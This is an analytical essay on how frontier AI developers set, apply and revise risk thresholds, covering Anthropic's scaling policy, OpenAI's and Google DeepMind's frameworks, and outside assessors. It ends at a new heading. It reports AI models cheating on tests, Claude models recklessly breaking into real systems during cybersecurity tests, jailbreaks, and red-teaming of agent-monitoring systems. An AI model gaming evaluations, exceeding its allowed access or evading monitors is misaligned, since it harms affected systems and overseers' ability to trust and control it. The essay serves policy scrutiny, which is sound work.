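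The safeguards for known weapons start with classifiers, separate AI programs that screen requests and answers in real time. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays people to look for jailbreaks (prompts that defeat the safeguards), gathers intelligence on attackers, and protects the model's weights, the numbers anyone would need to run a stolen copy.

Staff then assess the residual risk for each kind of threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. They state the results in words, such as "very low but not negligible" for the risk from known weapons with Claude Mythos Preview. For sabotage, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. Two of its eight main claims are that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that models are unlikely to have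 strong covert capabilities. This structure lets critics see which claim to challenge, but it gives no probability to compare with a limit of the kind Koessler and colleagues propose.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a Risk Report's assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The report needs both bodies' approval only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

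Anthropic publishes the report with some passages removed, and must disclose each removal. At least 200 employees receive the full text, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These readers would make a weak assessment harder to conceal, but they can't stop a release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) focuses on three areas of capability, including biological and chemical ones. In May 2026, the company described the framework as still the foundation for managing its most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new and irreversible. Staff write one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, which together form the basis for approving a model. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch objects that the sections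 on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

### Claude Opus 4 and the benefit of the doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The company had committed not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) was the next level of safeguards above those on its existing models.

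Anthropic's staff and outside experts tested whether Claude Opus 4 could help someone acquire a biological weapon. They ran uplift trials, gave the model long virology tasks, asked it specialist questions and had experts probe it for dangerous advice. Anthropic's *System card* for the model (2025) reports that the results did not rule out the kind of help that requires ASL-3 safeguards. The company therefore released the model with those safeguards, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold.

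The threshold drove the decision in this case. The tests measured a good deal but were inconclusive, and the same results would have permitted a release under ordinary safeguards if the policy had required proof of danger. Preparation also mattered, because if no ASL-3 safeguards had been ready, Anthropic would have had to choose between delaying Opus 4 and breaking its policy. Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before the release. They included access controls, immediate filtering, slower monitoring of completed exchanges and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

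### Claude Mythos Preview, restricted for another reason

Claude Mythos Preview looked unusually capable while in training. For the first time, Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before allowing widespread use inside the company, in case the model damaged internal systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. They found that it could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic gave the model to a few partners for defensive work but did not make it generally available.

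This was much stricter than anything Anthropic had done with Opus 4, but no threshold required it. Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and none of the four thresholds covers cyberattacks. The case shows that a developer can act on a danger its framework omits. But because Anthropic had not published a limit for hacking ability, outsiders could not tell what level would lead to a restriction, or what would justify lifting it.

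Two months later the company released a model of the same class to everyone. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, passes queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic had judged its new filters good enough for general release, again without a published threshold for cyberattacks to measure them against.

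The weapons thresholds did apply to Mythos Preview, and the system card shows in detail how Anthropic used them. These were the main biological tests:

| Test | Result Anthropic would consider notable | Result for Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | For known weapons, a median of at least 2; for new weapons, a 4 from a third of the experts (and at least three) | Median of 2; nobody gave a 4 |
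| Biologists write a protocol for recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average, out of 18 possible | 4.3 |
| Biologists plan a catastrophic scenario | One plan that the model substantially improved and that could credibly work | None |
| The model completes two long virology tasks | A score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| The model answers virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 |
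| The model analyses and designs RNA sequences | An average above three quarters of 57 human specialists, then above the best of them | Above three quarters; below the best |

The evidence on known weapons was mixed. Mythos Preview easily beat the experts on written questions, but the biologists it helped still made more than twice the maximum number of critical errors for the notable level. Anthropic concluded that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the threshold, and applied its safeguards. The company says that with these in place, whether a model has crossed the threshold matters less to the overall risk assessment.

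For new weapons, Anthropic had to rely mostly on expert opinion. The dozen or so specialists found that the model had broad knowledge and could cover weeks of reading in one session. But it tended to produce elaborate plans rather than simple ones, presented speculation as confidently as established fact, and built on users' mistaken assumptions without questioning them. Because of these faults, Anthropic judged that the model could not substitute for a leading scientist.

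The results of such trials are uncertain, partly because the groups are small. In the protocol trial, 12 people used Mythos Preview and only six worked with the internet alone. Participants with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while those in an earlier trial with its predecessor, Opus 4.5, averaged 5.6. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the Opus 4.5 group also had four days instead of three to do their 16 hours of work, and each group had only ten people, so a difference of one failure is weak evidence for a release decision.

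The wording of the threshold also needed interpretation. At the time, it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making people more productive. It set that reading aside, saying it had meant something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and rewrote the threshold in May. That probably was what it had intended, but it was interpreting its own threshold while assessing a model that might have crossed it.

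Judgement played an even larger part in the decision on automated research. Mythos Preview's abilities had improved faster than the previous trend, which could have meant that AI was accelerating its own development. Anthropic attributed the gains to other causes, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Because the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the most objective tests, the company had to rely on noisy trends and on reports from its staff about what the model did well or badly.

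### Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Since then, Anthropic has placed its strongest models between the two weapons thresholds, treating them as capable of helping with known weapons but not of replacing the experts needed for new ones. In June 2026, it called the finding on new weapons for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That might have been enough to cross the new-weapons threshold under the wording Anthropic had replaced two weeks earlier. In September, Anthropic held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

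Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the new-weapons threshold. This is an efficient way to assess a similar model, and plenty of test data supported the comparison. But any error in the judgement on Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5.

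On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one model with different safeguards. It judged that this model had not crossed the new-weapons threshold either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes the main results from the system card. Participants had 16 hours for one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare-earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the work unaided would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5.

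By that measure the model's help had nearly doubled in value in two months. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the report with the highest combined score came from a team that already had expertise in phages. The model still made mistakes about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. Anthropic gave these failures more weight than the time saved. That follows from the definition of the threshold, which concerns whether a model can replace a rare expert. Helping a team produce an unworkable plan faster does not meet it.

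Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision and thinks it unlikely that such a modest improvement took the model past the threshold. He objects to the method, in which staff gather a lot of data "and then we vibe", and wants Anthropic to explain what higher number would have counted as crossing the threshold. He also expects that people will one day notice a step change because somebody has found a way around the models' usual failures, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

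This doubt seems justified. The argument that a model is safe rests on specific weaknesses in the model, such as poor judgement about which plans are feasible. A user who has that judgement, or who builds software to check the model's plans, might compensate for this weakness. Trial participants may not work out how to do this in 16 hours, but a determined group could spend months on it. More demanding trials would help, but they are slow and need scarce specialists. MCNAIR raised the issue of the assessment's dependence on labour-intensive tests in its independent review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1.

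A developer can protect itself against discovering late that a model has crossed a threshold by adding safeguards early, and Anthropic has done this to some extent. It released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had introduced for Fable 5, although it judged that neither model had crossed the new-weapons threshold. If a model does cross it, Anthropic plans to extend existing protections to more kinds of use. A finding that Fable 5.2 had crossed might therefore have changed little for the general public. The judgement matters more for Mythos 5.2, because Anthropic invites organisations doing biomedical research to apply for it (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

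A developer can also change its safeguards while the threshold and the model stay the same. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. The company wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been right, since a filter that stops ordinary biologists hinders legitimate work. But when a company's margin of safety consists of broad filters, it loses that margin if it narrows them.

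Mowshowitz disputes the finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the automated-research threshold. He cites METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. On the narrower question of whether the model could fully automate the research staff's work, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely.

The dispute over speed is partly about whether to compare the pace of progress with its earlier pace or with what it would be without AI. Since July, Anthropic has specified that a model crosses the threshold only if overall progress accelerates. If AI makes research twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but progress slows for other reasons, the overall pace may stay the same and the model does not cross the threshold. Anthropic argues that a steady pace gives no reason to expect runaway improvement. A critic could answer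 that the company would then depend heavily on AI systems to do its research without having triggered the precautions meant for that situation. Anthropic also has more to lose from crossing this threshold than from crossing its other thresholds, because only this one can bring the conditional promises to delay into effect.

### Written plans and laboratory work

Nearly all of this biological evidence comes from work on paper or on a computer. Making a weapon also takes practical skill, and Anthropic acknowledges in the Mythos Preview system card that a large gap would remain between having even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

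*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

The models may still have helped despite a result like this. If the trial had two groups of equal size, the margin of error on the difference in their success rates could be as large as 16 percentage points, so the trial might easily have missed a gain of 10 points. It would probably have detected a gain of 25 points, the limit that Raman and colleagues propose. The result is therefore some evidence that models of that generation were below that limit for novices doing this kind of work.

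Opus 4 belongs to the same generation. In hindsight, its ASL-3 safeguards may have guarded against a smaller danger than the written tests suggested. That doesn't make the decision a mistake, because Anthropic had to act on what it knew, and the trial's results came out nine months after the release. The results are also weak evidence about Mythos 5.2, which is far more capable than any model the novices used.

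For thresholds, the trial suggests that high scores on written tests are weak evidence that a novice using the model could succeed in practice. Low scores are somewhat more informative, since a model that cannot help write a sound protocol will probably not be much help in carrying one out. But a model might be poor at planning an experiment and still be good at explaining why one has gone wrong, and a test that ends with a written plan would miss that.

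Laboratory trials are too slow to decide each release, but developers could use them to calibrate the faster written tests. If researchers gave people the same models in both kinds of study, they could learn which written-test scores tend to go with success in the laboratory. That relationship might remain useful after the models in the trial were out of date, and it would give a developer a better reason for setting its threshold for concern at 0.80 or any other score.

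## How developers have revised, relaxed or missed their own thresholds

Anthropic's current policy is its ninth version in less than three years. The company needed no outside approval for any of the changes, so it could keep or drop each threshold as it chose. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can also change their thresholds without outside approval. The successive versions are the best available evidence of whether a threshold constrains the company that wrote it.

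### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Staff would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods). They would design the tests to trigger a further sixfold increase before the model became dangerous. If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training while staff checked whether the test had been too cautious. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

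Anthropic now writes of most of the stronger safeguards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its promise to pause now covers only models past the automated-research threshold, and only under certain conditions. Anthropic has not promised to wait if a careless competitor is close behind, which is presumably the most likely situation.

The company publishes a log of its changes. Many of the relaxations came shortly before or after a model, or the company's own testing, conflicted with the rule.

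| Date | What Anthropic changed | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Extended the longest gap between full tests from three months to six, dropped the sixfold buffer, and made autonomous replication a prompt for more testing instead of a threshold | Its latest tests had finished three days late, and staff had not designed one set to show the buffer |
| March 2025 | Dropped its promise to define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | It first used ASL-3 safeguards two months later |
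| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop | It began using ASL-3 safeguards the same month |
| February 2026 | Dropped the general promise to pause, and the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work | Two weeks earlier, it had called that threshold increasingly difficult to rule out |
| May 2026 | Rewrote the new-weapons threshold | The month before, it had conceded that Mythos Preview met a very literal reading of the old one |
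| July 2026 | Specified that AI progress as a whole must accelerate for a model to cross the automated-research threshold | It had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a month earlier |

Some of these changes have good technical reasons. Anthropic concluded that a model with the replication skills it had first worried about would not need ASL-3 safeguards. It excluded insiders because the main biological danger was that many people would get an unguarded model, and a jailbreak seemed more likely to cause that than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The late tests were a trivial breach, and Anthropic disclosed it. The company said the delay had improved the tests and that a three-month cycle encouraged rushed work. It has also tightened its policy at times, as in April 2026, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

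The February 2026 rewrite is harder to attribute to better evidence. Anthropic gave three reasons for it. Its models had come close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, which left it with a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had moved slowly. Anthropic also might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone, since the research organisation RAND had judged its own strictest security standard "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would betray the policy's purpose. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, mention a further justification. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have brought very costly safeguards or even a pause.

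These reasons concern how burdensome a safeguard is and whether anyone else will adopt it. None is a finding that the models are less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. The rewrite also removed the research threshold that Anthropic had the most difficulty showing its models had not reached. Under the May 2025 policy, a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risk from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. The lowest research threshold is now roughly the old upper one. Anthropic clarified this threshold in April and again in July, each time ruling out a reading under which a model would cross it sooner.

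Still, the policy did constrain the company once. Anthropic says the policy led it to build its ASL-3 filters, and that the burden of introducing them was reasonable. So far, then, Anthropic has kept to a threshold when the burden was moderate, and has withdrawn the promises it expected to be ruinous before it had to meet them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In the first version of its framework, from December 2023, OpenAI graded the risk that remained after safeguards. It would release a model only if the grade was "medium" or below, and continue developing it only if the grade was "high" or below. In April 2025 it replaced these grades with the two capability thresholds it uses now. OpenAI can release a model that reaches the High threshold once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI commits to "halt further development" until it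 has specified adequate safeguards.

The new rule is not obviously weaker. Under the old one, OpenAI could also release a highly capable model if it judged the protections good enough. But the old rule required OpenAI to grade the remaining risk on a fixed scale, while the new one only requires it to judge that the risk is sufficiently small. AI Lab Watch objects that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to a model at the Critical threshold. If a company promises to halt until it has specified its safeguards, it gets to decide what will end the halt.

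OpenAI's models were further from posing severe risks when it made this change than Anthropic's were at the time of its rewrite. OpenAI said then that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or hacking, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of models that could. It said it made the revision because it needed to plan safeguards further ahead and test more frequent releases.

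The same revision removed persuasion as a risk category. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. But the separate framework that OpenAI published in 2026 to meet its legal duties covers harmful manipulation, a closely related risk.

Google DeepMind made a looser commitment from the start. The first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, said that if a model reached an early-warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or add further precautions. In February 2025, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic took much the same position a year later. The third version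 of Google DeepMind's framework, in September 2025, was stricter in some respects, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and extending safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

### When a competitor goes first

OpenAI's 2025 revision also introduced a clause that says OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", apparently meaning more protective than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the framework appeared.

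Anthropic had at first rejected this reasoning. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, it warned of a "race to the bottom" and said that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended the exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because the risk it added "would be small", and would press the US government to regulate. Writers at GovAI point out that this made all the commitments conditional in principle, including the promise to pause, which many readers had taken as binding.

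An example with invented numbers shows how such clauses can lower standards. Developers A and B have equally capable models, and half of all attackers use each. Both companies' safeguards let through 1% of misuse. B then releases a model that lets through 4%, which raises the overall share of misuse that gets through from 1% to 2.5%. A invokes its clause and relaxes its safeguards to let through 3%. A is still more protective than B, but the overall share is now 3.5%. Suppose B has a similar clause and underrates A's safeguards, because it sees successful jailbreaks but not A's private monitoring. If B believes A lets through 6%, B can relax to 5%, and A can follow to 4%. The overall share is then 4.5%, although each company believes it is the more careful one.

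However, A's restraint may achieve nothing. If attackers can switch freely, they will all use B's model once it lets through 4%, and 4% of misuse attempts will succeed whether A stays at 1% or relaxes to 3%. By staying at 1%, A would lose customers, and perhaps its influence on the field, without preventing any attacks. A's first adjustment therefore meets OpenAI's condition about overall risk if attackers switch freely, but fails it if they stay where they are, because it then adds a full percentage point to the overall success rate. A itself has to estimate how readily attackers switch, and it would profit from concluding that they do so freely.

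The argument from switching is much weaker for dangers that need no attacker. If each of two developers runs a 1% risk that its own model will cause a disaster through sabotage, the combined risk is almost 2%, and either company could nearly halve it by stopping. Anthropic answers that a developer that stops also loses the ability to do safety research, while less careful developers carry on. Williams and Freund accept that this collective problem is real, but they think it means Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did later that year by outlining a law to slow frontier development.

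A clause about competitors can also raise standards. Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is significantly better than its own and no more costly to adopt, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. The clause depends on companies publishing enough about their safeguards for others to copy them.

None of these clauses fits easily with the promise the companies made in Seoul. They said they would hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, and they made no exception for what rivals did. A company could reply that the Seoul text lets it define thresholds by any relevant risk factor, which might include what its competitors have released. But on that reading, the promise would restrain a company least when the whole industry was being careless.

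### Signatories with no threshold to revise

According to METR's list, four of the original 16 signatories (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had still not published any thresholds by December 2025, ten months after the deadline they had accepted.

These companies have faced no formal consequence for missing the deadline. They may even have avoided some criticism, because outsiders can compare Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 promises line by line but have no text from Mistral to examine. If damage to reputation is the only sanction, the companies that make the most detailed commitments have the most to lose.

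### Break-ins during testing

Thresholds usually take effect when a company is about to release a model, but in the summer of 2026 several models caused trouble during tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN (2026) and The Indian Express (2026) reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems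 during tests.

Some published thresholds do apply before release, but they fit these incidents poorly. Anthropic's sabotage threshold covers models that staff use internally, but only for sabotage that would irreversibly raise the odds of a global catastrophe, which is far more serious than the break-ins. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic set no threshold for hacking and promised only continued assessment. The February 2026 rewrite removed that promise without explanation, as GovAI noted. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but a single evaluation would probably not count as such a deployment.

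Anthropic's first policy came closer. In it, the company promised to log all internal use of ASL-3 models, including safety testing, and to watch the logs for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". Such monitoring might have caught a break-in early, but it would not have corrected the faulty network settings.

The incidents showed that thresholds do not cover the risks of testing. A developer has to test a model's hacking ability to find out whether it has crossed a threshold, and a capable model can do damage during the test. A threshold for testing would set a condition for running the test. For example, someone who had not built the test environment would have to confirm that it was cut off from the internet before staff gave hacking tasks to a model above a certain level of skill. This would be much less burdensome than delaying a release, and it would not depend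 on what competitors did.

### Telling a correction from a retreat

The best argument for letting developers revise their thresholds is that the early ones were guesses. Anthropic compared its 2023 policy to "building the airplane while flying it" and expected its sketches of the higher safety levels to look little like the final version. Keeping its original replication threshold would have required costly safeguards for models that, on its later analysis, did not need them. Staff who think a rule is pointless tend to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Williams and Freund argue on similar grounds that openly dropping the promise to pause was better than the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise, they say, it would have either paused and fallen behind or invoked the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding.

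A threshold is most useful when it stops a company from doing something it wants to do, and it can't do that if the company moves it whenever a model gets near. Williams and Freund concede that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a frank Risk Report will not draw the scrutiny that breaking a public promise would have. They also fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything.

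Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure when it rewrote the policy, so in a narrow sense it broke no rule. But the critics are right about the promise to pause, because the company withdrew it in response to pressure after readers had taken it as a limit on what the company would do in that situation.

A rule for revisions would have to separate new evidence about danger from new estimates of cost, so a developer that wanted to loosen a threshold would have to state what it had learned about the harm. The 2024 replication change would meet this requirement, but the February 2026 rewrite would not. The rule could also let stricter thresholds take effect immediately while limiting looser ones to models whose training had not yet begun. For models already in training or in use, the developer would publish its verdict under both the old and the new wording. Readers could then have seen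 whether Mythos 5 crossed the new-weapons threshold as it was worded two weeks before the model's release.

Anthropic's recent changes all took effect while its work continued. Under its 2023 policy, if a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, the company had to stop training first. If it then decided that the test had been too cautious, it had to write a better one and update the policy before resuming. Each day spent on the revision prolongs the pause, so a company that has already stopped has less to gain from inventing a reason to revise.

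Some loosening of thresholds for competitive reasons may be right, because one developer pausing alone might do more harm than good. But a developer cannot show this by testing its own model, because it depends on what rivals and attackers will do and on how much risk the public should bear in the meantime. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. For changes made for competitive reasons, the rule would need to give the final decision to someone who gains nothing from the next release.

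## How outside assessors test whether a threshold has been crossed

Outside assessors do not profit from a company's next release, so they have less reason than its managers to interpret test results favorably. They can do three jobs, which need different kinds of access.

| Job | What the assessor receives | What the assessor does | What the finding can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the model's capability | The model, ideally with a version that does not refuse, for days or weeks before release | Sets tasks and compares the results with the threshold | The verdict on whether the model has crossed |
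| Test the safeguards | The protected model, and sometimes details of the filters and monitoring | Tries to defeat them | Repairs, and the estimate of residual risk |
| Audit the developer | Internal reports, test records and interviews, for weeks or months | Checks the developer's evidence and whether it followed its framework | The developer's written case, and how far others believe it |

In the assessments described below, the developer kept the final decision on what to do about the findings.

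### Measuring what a model can do

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how difficult the first job has become. OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual guardrails. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire and let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

METR tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon of ten hours means that a model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person ten hours. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40. When it left them out, the estimate was 71 hours,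 with an interval from 13 to 11,400. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so METR's conclusion relied partly on the developer's own measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

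Governments also test capability, but they do not always say what they measure. In August 2026 the Trump administration finalised voluntary tests of how well the most advanced US models can hack, but an official did not immediately say which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Without the metrics, outsiders cannot tell whether a tested model is below any particular limit.

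### Trying to defeat the safeguards

Safeguard tests have changed developers' behaviour most directly, because a working attack is hard to dispute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). CAISI found an attack that could take control of the computer session ChatGPT Agent was using. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it access to prototypes of the safeguards and to versions of the model without refusals, and AISI sent back more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

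CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without the company's help because anyone can download their weights. It reported in September 2025 that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI could not compare this result with DeepSeek's own threshold because the company had not published one.

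METR's staff have also attacked the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system, and another spent three weeks on OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. Both projects, published in March and October 2026, found new vulnerabilities.

A threshold that allows release once risk is "sufficiently minimized" depends on the flaws nobody has found, and a list of known flaws does not show how many remain. A developer can make a rough estimate if it hires two teams to work separately, but not if it hires only one. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are on both lists (the numbers are invented). The second team found four of the first team's ten, or 40%. If it found the same share of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total,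 of which the teams have found 14 and missed six. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

### Checking the developer's reasoning

An assessor can also examine the argument a developer makes from its own evidence, as METR has repeatedly done for Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the full and redacted drafts of a report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR also reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

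METR was more critical of another report on Opus 4.6, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on this evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

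METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but considered the evidence for it inadequate. METR's updated review also noted that the report relied substantially on unpublished internal tests, monitoring and survey results. Other outsiders therefore could not repeat the check.

In a full audit, the auditor would also check whether the company did what its framework required, including whether staff ran the tests on time, the promised safeguards were switched on, and the right people approved the release. Anthropic finished a set of tests three days late in 2024, and the public learned of the delay from the company's own disclosure. METR has mostly reviewed arguments about risk instead, and has said that it never intended to claim to have audited anything.

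### Why assessors can disagree about the same results

Raman and colleagues propose that a threshold be worded specifically enough that several evaluators with access to the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed it.

OpenAI's biological threshold would probably not lead all assessors to the same verdict, because it depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help. Suppose two assessors run a trial together and find that 20% of novices succeed at a task without the model and 30% succeed with it. One assessor considers the increase of ten percentage points meaningful and the other does not. More data would not settle the disagreement, because they already agree about what the model does. The company can accept the interpretation it prefers without misreporting anything.

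A numerical threshold helps only if it also specifies how to calculate the number. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol would exceed a hypothetical threshold of a 100-hour time horizon if cheating counted as success, but not if it counted as failure.

Anthropic's automated-research threshold depends on a doubling in the pace of AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tested for this by comparing recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that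 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

These figures fall on both sides of two, and people have read them differently. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessors agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

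The disagreement matters because crossing this threshold can trigger Anthropic's conditional promises to delay a model. Anthropic could make disagreement less likely by specifying the index, the baseline period and the models to count, and by adding a rule for uncertain results. The two rules that Raman and colleagues mention for uplift studies would lead to opposite conclusions here, because the best estimate is below two and the upper end of the interval is above two. With either rule, all assessors would reach the same conclusion, but testing the upper end would trigger precautions much earlier.

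### When a model behaves differently under test

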